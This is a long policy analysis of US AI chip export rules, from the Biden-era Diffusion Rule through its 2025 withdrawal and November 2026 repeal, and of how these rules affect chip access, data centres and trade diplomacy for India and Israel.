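The rule's exception let a company order up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and most Israeli companies would never have ordered more. They would therefore have avoided the long waits at the US Commerce Department that Globes described. The Jerusalem Post understated the exception by treating the 1,700 as a three-year total. Start-ups that rented their computing power needed no licence.

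Data centre builders had more reason to worry. The SDS server farm in Modi'in planned to expand to 45 megawatts, and another company was planning a 50-megawatt centre at Neve Yamin by 2027. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the two sites together could power about 63,000 H100s, more than the entire country cap. Neither site would have been filled with GPUs, and chips bought by an operator with VEU status would not have counted towards the cap. Still, projects of this size could quickly have used up Katzir's comfortable margin if Israel had begun to build for AI on a large scale. Operators would also have had to wait for Washington to decide on each big order while paying for land, power and cooling.

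In The Jerusalem Post, a lawyer who advises on AI regulation argued that the cap mattered little because Israel is small and better suited to designing chips than to housing large numbers of them, and because the cap would restrict Israel less each year as chips improved. The first point is reasonable, although the plans in Modi'in and Neve Yamin suggest that investors saw some room for growth. The second is mistaken because a faster chip would have used up more of the cap.

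The 7% limit was no immediate obstacle to the largest American cloud companies building in Israel. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them there, which would have needed about 105 megawatts. Amazon's three Israeli server farms used 12 megawatts each, 36 in total, and only part of that would have been for AI. But Globes's concern about incentives was reasonable. A company choosing between Israel and Spain would have had to track its share of chips against the limit in Israel but not in Spain, and might have picked Spain to avoid the trouble.

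Government ministries also worried that Israeli entrepreneurs would start their AI companies in unrestricted countries, Globes reported. The rule gave most founders little reason to move, because they could keep their engineers in Tel Aviv and rent chips abroad. But a company that wanted to train a model at the very frontier would have faced restrictions on buying chips, and on renting them for that purpose, if its headquarters were in Israel. Moving the headquarters to a favoured country would have solved much of this, even if the engineers stayed. Israel would then have lost mainly some tax revenue and control, rather than talent.

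Few Israeli companies were trying to train such models. Sahar Millis, who runs an AI start-up and teaches at Reichman University, told the Knesset that foreign technology giants already employed the best Israeli specialists, at salaries local companies could not match. He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the country could manage a cluster of 15,000 GPUs. If he was right, competition for skilled people threatened Israeli AI more than the cap did.

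Axios described the immediate damage as mostly to Israel's reputation, which fits what the officials said in January. A bad reputation can also harm the economy if it leads investors to choose another country. No one can know how many would have done so, because the rule never restricted a shipment.

### Criticism of Israel's own AI policy

Many of the Israelis who disliked the rule blamed their own government at least as much as Washington. Sobelman told the committee that relaxing would be a serious mistake even if Trump cancelled the restrictions, because Israel had been falling in international AI rankings since long before the rule. He suspected that this decline had made Israel less valuable to Washington and helped to put it in Tier 2. This is a weak guess, since, as he noted himself, New Zealand made Tier 1 with an economy about half the size of Israel's.

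Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* called Israel's weak position in AI more concerning than the American restrictions. It criticized short-sighted initiatives and the lack of a long-term plan. The venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg accused the government of amateurism in a recorded message to the committee. The press quoted this among the reactions to the rule, but he had recorded the message before BIS announced the rule.

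A source close to the defence establishment told Calcalist that Israel had strained relations with Washington by using Chinese-built infrastructure. In February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world with a cheap and capable model, *The Temptation of Chinese AI* (Sobelman and Genkin, 2025) warned Israel against taking Chinese technological shortcuts. Such shortcuts would have made Tier 1 status even harder to get.

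The critics disagreed on a remedy. Sobelman wanted enough computing power to put Israel among the world leaders, while the national supercomputer had a budget of about 290 million shekels. Katzir thought Israel needed machines in the world's top 50 but not the top 10, because reaching the top 10 would cost about ten times as much and serve fewer users. Daniel Schreiber, co-founder of the insurance company Lemonade, considered the race to build chips and the largest models already lost. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Schreiber wanted the state to loosen regulation and become a demanding customer for Israeli AI products.

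Katzir and Schreiber have the better case on cost, because few Israeli companies needed a giant cluster. Sobelman was right that a country that stops advancing will fall behind. The *NVIDIA Corporation* page of TOP500, the official supercomputer ranking, shows that Israel-1 had fallen to 66th place by November 2026.

Innovation Minister Gila Gamliel accepted part of the criticism when she reported to parliament on 17 February. According to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 59 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025) ("Protocol No. 59 of a meeting of the Science and Technology Committee"), she contrasted the $500 billion that Trump had just announced for AI with Israel's 1 billion shekels. She said the Israeli sum covered two years, and someone in the room corrected this to five. The American figure consisted largely of private investment plans, so the two sums were not directly comparable, but 200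 million shekels a year (about $55 million) was little for a country that claimed to be a leader in AI. Gamliel said that the Prime Minister's Office would now take charge of AI policy and provide more resources.

The argument continued when a national committee later produced a much more expensive plan. *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* (Sobelman and Genkin, 2025) criticized the plan for pursuing a status symbol. The national supercomputer was already behind schedule when the Biden administration announced the chip rule. It opened to applications only in January 2026, eight months after the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule.

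## US chip export rules from the May 2025 withdrawal to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025 but did not remove it from the regulations until 19 November 2026. During those 18 months, the regulations still required a licence for every H100 shipped to India or Israel, but BIS had told its officers not to enforce that requirement, so ordinary buyers in both countries did not need a licence in practice. Since November 2026, Indian buyers have not legally needed one either, and the same is very probably true of Israeli buyers.

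### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Indians and Israelis had made much the same complaint since January. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement officers not to apply the rule. He promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name any.

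BIS also promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that BIS gave no timetable and did not describe what the replacement would contain. Governments that had been preparing to negotiate over their caps no longer faced any, but they did not know what would come next.

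On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and how companies could spot diversion. The new administration had dropped the limits on how many chips a friendly country could buy but remained concerned about who used them.

### Whether India and Israel needed licences before November 2026

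The May 2025 policy was an order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig stressed in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* that it did not formally rescind the rule. In June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still contained the licence requirement for "any destination worldwide". Anyone reading it then would have concluded that a company in Pune or Haifa needed a licence for a single H100, unless an exception applied.

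On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the practical question of whether exporters still needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. Exporters had been asking because the Diffusion Rule had moved this 2023 requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing.

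BIS said its policy of non-enforcement covered only buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It therefore covered an Indian hospital or an Israeli start-up, but not an Alibaba subsidiary in Mumbai.

Greenberg Traurig notes that the policy left the licence requirements from before 2025 unchanged, so a Saudi company still had to apply for a licence, as it had since 2023. India and Israel had both been exempt under the 2023 rule, and BIS had in effect restored that exemption.

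The arrangement still carried some risk for sellers, because Kessler or a successor could have withdrawn the instruction without writing a new regulation. A cautious exporter, or a bank lending for a data centre, might reasonably have wanted a firmer assurance than a press release. The risk was probably small, since the administration had publicly condemned the rule, but it lasted until November 2026.

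### Accounts of delays and case-by-case review

Some accounts from this period say that chip exports to countries such as India were subject to case-by-case review, and blame staff losses at BIS for long delays. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of licence applications waiting. These accounts seem to contradict BIS's guidance, but a backlog delays only exports that need a licence. It could hold up a Saudi order for H100s for months without affecting an identical order from an Indian company.

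In American export law, "case-by-case review" describes how officials assess a licence application. It does not establish that a buyer needs a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced this kind of review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The change did not concern India or Israel, but a reader who combined it with the worldwide licence requirement still printed in the regulations could easily have concluded that officials were reviewing Indian orders one at a time.

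Indian and Israeli buyers could still have faced delays if a supplier applied for a licence as a precaution, or if the buyer had a Chinese parent company and so fell under the 2023 rules. Neither kind of delay would have resulted from the countries' placement in Tier 2.

### Separate deals for the Gulf states

After May 2025, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments and did not publish a new set of tiers. The most visible negotiations were in the Gulf, where buyers had needed licences since 2023. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Diffusion Rule's standard cap would have allowed each country about 13,200 GB300s through ordinary licences by the end of 2027, and even a doubled cap would have been too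 small for either approval.

The United States widened the UAE's access in July 2026. In BIS's August table of country groups, the UAE appears in one of the favourable A groups and none of the unfavourable D groups, while Israel is still in three D groups. The UAE had needed chip licences in 2023, unlike Israel. BIS still limited the UAE's use of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to approved organisations there.

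On 23 November 2026, Qatar gained approval for 300,000 chips. That is six times the Diffusion Rule's country cap if the chips are H100s, and more than 20 times if they are GB300s. Qatar and Saudi Arabia remained in the D groups in August, so their access still depended on US approval.

The Gulf states were bargaining for permission that Indian and Israeli companies did not need, so these figures do not mean that they had a stronger right to buy chips than India and Israel. But the deals show that Washington was willing to approve far more chips for a former Tier 2 country than the Biden administration's standard cap allowed. The Diffusion Rule's caps were low, but anyone could read them and use them to plan. The drawback of negotiating country by country was that a government in 2026 had no published limit or conditions to work from.

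### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, formally repealed the January 2025 rule. Most of it concerns China's use of chips in other countries. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the agency to issue it. A government that wants to influence the next version may therefore have to persuade officials outside BIS as well.

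BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement and most of the related provisions. The deleted provisions include the small-order exception, the list of favoured countries, the scheme for approved data centres and the controls on model weights, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). BIS kept the exception for companies that design and make chips, and its claim to jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

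BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. All five had been in Tier 2, and none was in a D group in August 2026, so buyers there had faced no more restrictions than buyers in India.

American companies do not need licences for their own data centres in the five countries if exporters report the shipments. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting period began on 1 December. Gayed calls the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That description fits India much better than Singapore, where a local company now has to apply for chips that an American competitor can import without a licence.

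The table shows who needs a licence for a large order of H100s. The middle column shows what BIS enforced rather than the written law, which required a licence in every case.

| Buyer and destination | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company in India | No licence | No licence |
| Israeli company in Israel | No licence | Very probably no licence |
| Indian or Israeli company in Singapore | No licence | Licence |
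| American company in Singapore | No licence | No licence, but reporting |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in India | Licence | Licence |

India's position is simple because it is in no D group and is not one of the five countries. Israel's depends on whether BIS also restored the old exemption for groups A:5 and A:6, which had covered Israel despite its D:4 listing. Without the exemption, exports to Israel would need licences that they did not need even in 2023.

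That is unlikely, because Morrison Foerster describes the change as a return to the prior requirements, which included the exemption. BIS had kept the exemption for weaker chips throughout, and Israel was still in an A group in August. The agency's summary presents the five countries as the additions and does not mention Israel, which would have been an odd omission if the change had newly restricted a close military partner. An exporter with a large Israeli order would still be wise to check the amended wording of § 742.6.

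None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists requires an agreement between governments for a large order. India and Israel no longer face a cap, which such an agreement could have doubled.

### The power to add countries

The Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

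India has some reason to take the warning seriously. The new list includes Malaysia, the main source of the servers that Shreya Life Sciences sold to Russia in 2024, but not India, whose law allowed the company to export them. This may be because US officials now worry more about chips reaching China than Russia. Morrison Foerster says the rule came amid attention to diversion to China and expected pressure from Congress. A similar case with a Chinese buyer could therefore harm India more than the Shreya case did.

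In January 2025, Gregory Allen spoke about smuggling through Israeli territory and named Singapore in the same conversation. Singapore is now one of the five on the list, but Israel is not. Israel's absence proves little about whether chips were smuggled through it. The November rule gave BIS an obvious chance to act on any strong evidence of such smuggling, but the administration might have spared Israel for political reasons.

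A country added to the list would be worse off for small orders than under the Diffusion Rule, because the small-order exception no longer exists. A university in Singapore, for example, must now apply for a licence even for a modest order, unless another exception applies, and wait for a decision from an agency with a history of backlogs. But the new rule sets no national cap, so a large buyer that gets its licences would not have to compete for a fixed allocation.

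If BIS added India and included the same exemption for American companies, Amazon and Microsoft could keep filling their Indian data centres while Reliance and Tata had to apply for licences. Indian industry complained about this kind of advantage in 2025. The Indian and Israeli governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Data centres with Chinese customers

One part of the November rule already applies in India and Israel. Exporters need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to its foreign subsidiary. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, which is less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly small-order allowance.

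The restriction closes a gap that BIS had left open. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore legally rent ones located in another country.

Suppose an Indian operator rents 400 H100s in Mumbai and another 400 in Chennai to the same Chinese customer. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if the two share resources and balance work as a single system, BIS counts them together. The total would be about 12.6 million TPP, and the restriction would apply. It also applies if the operator bought the chips for Indian customers and took on the Chinese one later, though the operator itself may then need the licence. Chips built into foreign-made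 servers are covered too.

Operators already supplying this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed or products for an online shop. It will consider other applications case by case. Even operators with no Chinese business will have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

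Indian and Israeli customers gain from the repeal of the Diffusion Rule's limits on renting them chips to train the very largest models. The November rule restricts rentals when the customer or its parent company is headquartered in a listed country, and neither India nor Israel is listed. An Israeli company could now rent 50,000 H100s in Finland to train such a model without US government permission.

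The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories that make or package advanced processors must presume that a design is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a place that needs licences for AI chips. An Indian start-up designing its own processor should avoid the tighter treatment as long as India stays off the list and the start-up has no parent company in a restricted country. Whether Israel's many chip designers avoid it again depends on the exemption for group A:6.

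## India's access to chips since the withdrawal

Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an Indian company with no Chinese parent could order as many H100s as it could pay for. Indian analysts welcomed this but worried that future access would depend on bargaining with the Trump administration. Relations between the two governments soon worsened over tariffs, but India kept its access to chips. By October 2026, the government's GPU programme had more capacity than Indian users were renting, and companies had announced data centres many times larger than the old country cap.

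### Relief and new worries in 2025

There was no backlog of blocked orders for the withdrawal to release, and the Takshashila Institution was relieved about its effect on later projects. Many foreign companies run engineering offices in India. Takshashila had feared that under the rule these offices might find the country's chip allowance used up, or need permission to buy chips, and that advanced work would then move to Tier 1 countries.

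Takshashila also thought that, since companies could now buy all the chips they needed, the state should reconsider its emphasis on sovereign AI compute and turn to other priorities. The government did not follow this advice.

Tejashwini V (2025), in *Trump's AI Gambit*, called India's placement both a practical hurdle and a symbolic slight. The article, published in June, predicted that access would keep depending on good relations with Washington and advised Indian companies to seek national VEU status. That advice was already out of date, because BIS was no longer enforcing the limits that made the status useful. The concern about future access was more reasonable, because the withdrawn rule had set out how many chips an Indian company could buy until 2027. Companies could buy more after the withdrawal, but BIS had not described the replacement rule it promised.

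Both analyses also warned about the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require advanced chips to carry location tracking. Takshashila worried about surveillance and higher costs, and Tejashwini V mentioned fears of "kill switches" in critical infrastructure. As Takshashila describes it, the bill covers tracking and reports of diversion, but not remote shutdown. Still, India disliked having to ask the US for permission to buy chips, so it would probably also dislike tracking that helps the US locate them.

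### Tariffs and the trade framework of February 2026

Relations between India and the United States deteriorated in the summer of 2025. The United States had charged a 10% baseline tariff on Indian goods since April and added 15% in August, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. A further 25%, a penalty for buying Russian oil, brought the total to 50%. Raja Mohan (2026) writes in *India and the United States* that Trump's involvement in the conflict between India and Pakistan that May also revived an old Indian suspicion that Washington favours Pakistan.

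US tariffs on Indian goods had no direct effect on chips going to India, but they made it an awkward time for India to ask for firmer guarantees.

On 6 February 2026 the United States and India agreed on a framework for an interim trade deal. Washington would lower its tariff on Indian goods to 18%, according to DGA Group's *U.S. and India Announce Framework for Interim Trade Agreement* (2026). The same day, Washington removed the oil penalty on condition that India stop the purchases that had prompted it. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including technology products.

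In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two countries undertake to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data-centre goods. The statement sets no number of chips and makes no promise about American export licences. The only licensing procedures it mentions are India's own, which India agreed to eliminate where they delay or limit imports of American information technology.

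Business Today (2026) reported that industry observers saw the framework as strategic reassurance, although it did not immediately change export rules. That seems a fair reading. Another clause, on export-control cooperation, could matter more to India's access in the long run. It could help prevent another case like Shreya's.

IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted that India and the United States had still not signed their trade deal in November, though the White House had counted it as an achievement. Two weeks later, India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the talks were nearly finished but signing had to wait for a new American tariff system, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026). Since Indian buyers need no licence, the delay has not legally blocked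 any chips.

### Pax Silica and the fate of the TRUST roadmap

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to computing. Its first members signed a declaration in December 2025 without India. On 12 January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would receive an invitation the next month. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, called this "a recognition of the trust", as reported in Lokmat Times' *India's inclusion in Pax Silica reflects strategic trust* (2026).

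India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, on the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Fortune (2026) described this as a significant warming in US-India relations after the friction over Russian oil. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) called the group's approach an about-turn from the Diffusion Rule, because the declaration aims to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Bhandari noted that no licensing requirement was attached "yet" and advised Indians not to celebrate until the details were settled.

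Raja Mohan went further and wrote that Trump was "effectively upgrading India". This is plausible politically, since India had gone from a capped country to a member of a group that included Japan and Britain. But nothing changed legally in February, because Indian companies could already buy chips freely. Raja Mohan also wrote that Tier 2 status had capped India's GPU imports and obstructed its ability to train large models. The rule would have capped imports, but BIS abandoned it before exporters had to comply.

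At the same summit the two governments issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". In the text, printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), they say they intend to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI", but this does not entitle India to any chip shipments. The partnership soon extended beyond India. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is a multi-country version with a similar opening, and 35 nations had signed it by June, according to the South Asian Herald (2026).

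The bilateral statement also refers to the TRUST initiative and adopts its aims for data centres, processors and AI models. Neither government appears to have published the finished "Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure" that Modi and Trump promised in February 2025. Later documents keep the aims but lack the list of obstacles and remedies that companies had hoped for.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries including India, Israel and Singapore signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies together and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains. The business site Makhana Mornings noted that the declaration gives no automatic access to controlled technology. Four days after the signing, BIS began requiring licences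 for advanced chips going to Singapore, so India cannot rely on its own signature to protect its access.

The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technologies. For India, this is more an obligation than a benefit, but meeting it would remove one of the most likely reasons for new restrictions.

### The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs

The government continued to add GPUs after the withdrawal. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, have won bids to supply the IndiaAI Mission. The first round's 18,693 GPUs included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The latest round is due to add 10,000 more GPUs.

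In April 2025 MeitY expected the first two rounds to supply more than 33,000 GPUs. The latest 10,000 would bring the total to at least 43,000, even without the third round, if all of them arrive. Suppliers had installed 14,461 by February 2025, and chips already in India would not have counted against the old cap. The remaining 28,500 or so would have counted. If all were H100s, they would total about 450 million TPP, or 57% of the 790 million cap.

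If the latest 10,000 chips were B200s instead, the share would rise to 83%, with more than a year until the next allocation. The Biden administration's cap could therefore have covered the government's programme, as Indian officials predicted in January 2025, but it would have left little room for anyone else who needed an ordinary licence.

The mission struggled to find users in 2026. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The suppliers asked for permission to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. Among these foreign sales, BIS's November rule restricts large rentals to Chinese-owned customers. Under new terms for the latest round, the Indian government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it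 on to start-ups and researchers when they apply.

Figures in an August reply to parliament also suggest modest use. The mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The first round's GPUs alone could supply that many hours in three weeks of continuous running. This comparison probably exaggerates how idle the GPUs were, because the reply listed support for 20 Indian foundation models separately and suppliers can also rent GPUs to unsubsidised customers.

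The state's own computers remain small. The government has ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 million trillion operations a second) for a data centre in Delhi. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, the system amounts to 18 million TPP and would have fitted within the small-order exception. A separate public programme had 40 supercomputers for science and weather forecasting by September, with a combined 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

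### Private and foreign-owned data centres

The largest Indian projects are still only announcements. Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026). Tejashwini V puts Reliance's planned site at Jamnagar at three gigawatts, while Outlook Business puts it at one. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale AI hub at Visakhapatnam.

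The table compares these plans and the government's chips with the former country cap. It counts the mission's first round as H100s and Yotta's GPUs as B200s, and assumes 600,000 H100s per gigawatt. The larger figures are rough.

| Project | Latest known status | Size | TPP | Compared with the cap | Likely route under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, first round | At least 14,461 installed | 18,693 GPUs | 295 million | 37% | Mostly none needed, as already in India |
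| IndiaAI Mission, latest round | Planned | 10,000 GPUs | 158–360 million | 20–46% | Ordinary licences or small orders |
| Government AI system, Delhi | Ordered | 1.1 exaflops | 18 million | 2% | Small-order exception |
| Yotta, Delhi | Announced | 95,000 GPUs | 3.4 billion | 4 times | National VEU |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Announced | 1 gigawatt | 9.5 billion | 12 times | Universal VEU |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | Announced | 3 gigawatts | 28 billion | 36 times | None for the whole site |

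Yotta's plan is the clearest example of an Indian project that the rule would have affected. It is four times the country cap, so Yotta would have needed national VEU status, probably after an agreement between the US and Indian governments. With that status, it could have installed 95,000 B200s by the end of 2026. If Yotta wants the faster GB300s, 95,000 of them would total about 5.7 billion TPP, more than even the 2027 ceiling for an approved company. The plan's price of nearly $80,000 per GPU suggests recent chips, though it may include buildings and networking.

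The rule would have barred Google from placing more than 7% of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country. To fill a gigawatt of capacity in India, Google would have needed the equivalent of more than 8.5 million H100s worldwide. The limit might therefore have slowed the project without preventing its early stages. Reliance's full 2027 allowance as an approved company would have filled less than a fifth of Jamnagar.

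These comparisons support the warning Indian industry leaders gave in early 2025 that the rule would later restrict large data centres. They are weaker evidence that the rule would have reduced the number of chips running in India by the end of 2026, because companies often announce sites years before they fill them, and some never fill them.

American companies will own much of the planned capacity. Krishnan said at an industry event in January 2026 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced about $70 billion of investment in India within a few months, more than 50 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. He thought Indians could "ride on the back of" that computing power to build further. The government is also working on a sovereign cloud for itself and for certain restricted users, who could not rely so easily on American-owned capacity.

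### Are Indian companies short of computing power?

A 2026 article in Just Security gives a much bleaker account, arguing that the Trump administration replaced the Diffusion Rule with an ad hoc review of each licence. BIS, which had lost 20% of its staff in a year, published no criteria and took months over approvals that used to take weeks. Indian firms were "starving for compute access". Defence companies had responded by building "chip-agnostic" software, which can run on Indian or older processors, to avoid depending on American hardware.

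The article describes this as a military risk. India and the United States want to jointly track submarines with fleets of maritime drones, which must exchange sensor data within milliseconds. If the two countries build their software on different foundations, the drones may not work together. Joint cyber defence could also suffer because, according to the article, American systems would reject software not built on American technology.

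Most Indian buyers needed no licence in practice, so the first step of the argument is wrong for them. This also answers the article's complaint that Trump took Nvidia's chief executive to a meeting with Xi Jinping to arrange chip sales, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio brought India no similar offer. Unlike most Indian buyers, Chinese buyers needed permission. Delays at BIS could still affect defence companies that need licences for other sensitive goods.

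The claim about starvation is not backed by a named Indian company or a figure for computing power, and the official's complaint of low demand for GPUs directly contradicts it. Some evidence does support the claim. In July 2026 IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw assured industry leaders that India would expand its computing capacity because this was "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). Bhandari calls raw computing power a key constraint on Indian AI, but notes that India already uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own processors.

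Both accounts can be partly true. Ten companies supplied the first round's 18,693 GPUs, an average of fewer than 1,900 each, while a developer training a very large model needs many thousands in one cluster. A start-up may also want GPUs it cannot afford at commercial prices, even when a supplier has some idle. Faster American licensing would do little to solve these problems of scale and money.

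Indian developers also have ordinary reasons to write software that runs on any chip. The IndiaAI Mission's suppliers offer processors from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, and a program written only for Nvidia's chips cannot easily run on the others. Krishnan described this variety as deliberate policy, saying the government would not buy only Nvidia GPUs. Portable software does not have to separate the two militaries, because it can also run on American chips. A model cut down to suit old processors might be slower or less capable, but that is a narrower problem than the one Just Security describes.

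The article is more convincing about the future. A weapon system can stay in service for decades, and no American promise about chips has lasted nearly that long. The US capped India's previously free access in January 2025 and lifted the cap in May, and since November 2026 the Commerce Secretary has been able to add countries to the licence list. An Indian defence company could sensibly prepare for a change of policy even if it has never had to wait for a chip. Bhandari makes the related recommendation that Washington promise not to arbitrarily withdraw American AI technology from countries that adopt it.

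### Plans for an Indian GPU

Vaishnaw said in 2025 that India aimed to have its own GPUs by 2029. The Takshashila Institution suggested that this could be a response to American attempts to control the technology. The timing fits, since the government was already discussing an Indian GPU with industry and a state research body in the week after the Diffusion Rule came out. But the link is Takshashila's inference, and officials have usually given broader reasons. Krishnan spoke in January 2026 of strategic autonomy and of offering the world "one more production line". In its August reply to parliament, the government spoke of reducing dependence on overseas technologies in general.

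India's progress is easier to see in the wider chip industry than in the GPU. The government has approved 12 semiconductor manufacturing projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (roughly $18 billion), and three have started commercial production, ANI reports. It has given 315 universities professional chip-design software, and a state laboratory at Mohali makes the chips their students design. Krishnan estimates that India has 20% of the world's chip designers, many of them in the local offices of foreign companies, and wants more of their work to become Indian intellectual property.

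None of this competes with the H100, and no Indian GPU of that class appears to have reached production by December 2026. Takshashila thought India had good reason to develop a basic capability but was unlikely to do so quickly, because it relies heavily on foreign software and machinery. Takshashila also expected American help to depend partly on what India could offer in return. Krishnan does not propose to shut out foreign chips in the meantime. He asked why India should restrict access to a technology merely because it was not Indian.

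## Israel's access to chips since the withdrawal

Israel regained its access to chips in May 2025 on the same terms as India, and it did not have to sign anything in return. Over the next 18 months it joined several American-led agreements whose members promise to protect sensitive technology, though none of them seems to have led to a new Israeli law. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030. That is at least nine times the computing power that the old country cap allowed, though these companies could also have obtained chips outside the cap.

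### Promises to protect technology

A House member introduced the America–Israel AI Cooperation Act on 8 May 2025, just before the withdrawal, and it was referred to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, the bill would have required BIS to change Israel's treatment when it finalised the rule. The withdrawal left the bill with little purpose.

In December 2025, Israel took part in the founding conference of Pax Silica. JNS's *Israel joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to shape global AI economy* lists nine participating countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and reports that they committed to protecting sensitive technologies from hostile actors. A commentary in CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, took this as proof that Israel had left the restricted category and joined a "gold club" with secure access to chips.

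That overstates what Pax Silica offers. Israel had left the restricted category seven months earlier, along with every other capped country. Membership did not protect Singapore, where BIS began requiring licences in November 2026. The group is also no longer very exclusive. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by June 2026. He supports the group but acknowledges criticism that it is unfocused and non-binding.

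Israel's main bilateral agreement followed on 16 January 2026. JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, were among those who launched it in Jerusalem. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) covers AI, semiconductors, space, robotics and energy. Its list of areas for cooperation begins with "Protection of Sensitive Research Technologies". Under the agreement, Israel is to become a secure "Pax Silica node". The statement does not specify a number of chips and makes no promise about export licences. It creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money.

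This partnership resembles the "trusted technology" deal that Israel left unfinished before the Diffusion Rule. According to Globes, the two countries would have formed a strategic technology forum under that deal, and in return Israel would have considered ways to prevent leaks, which required legislation. The January statement provides for the forum, with an existing bilateral economic group as its steering committee. On safeguards, it includes only a "renewed focus" and leaves any legal changes to each country's own procedures.

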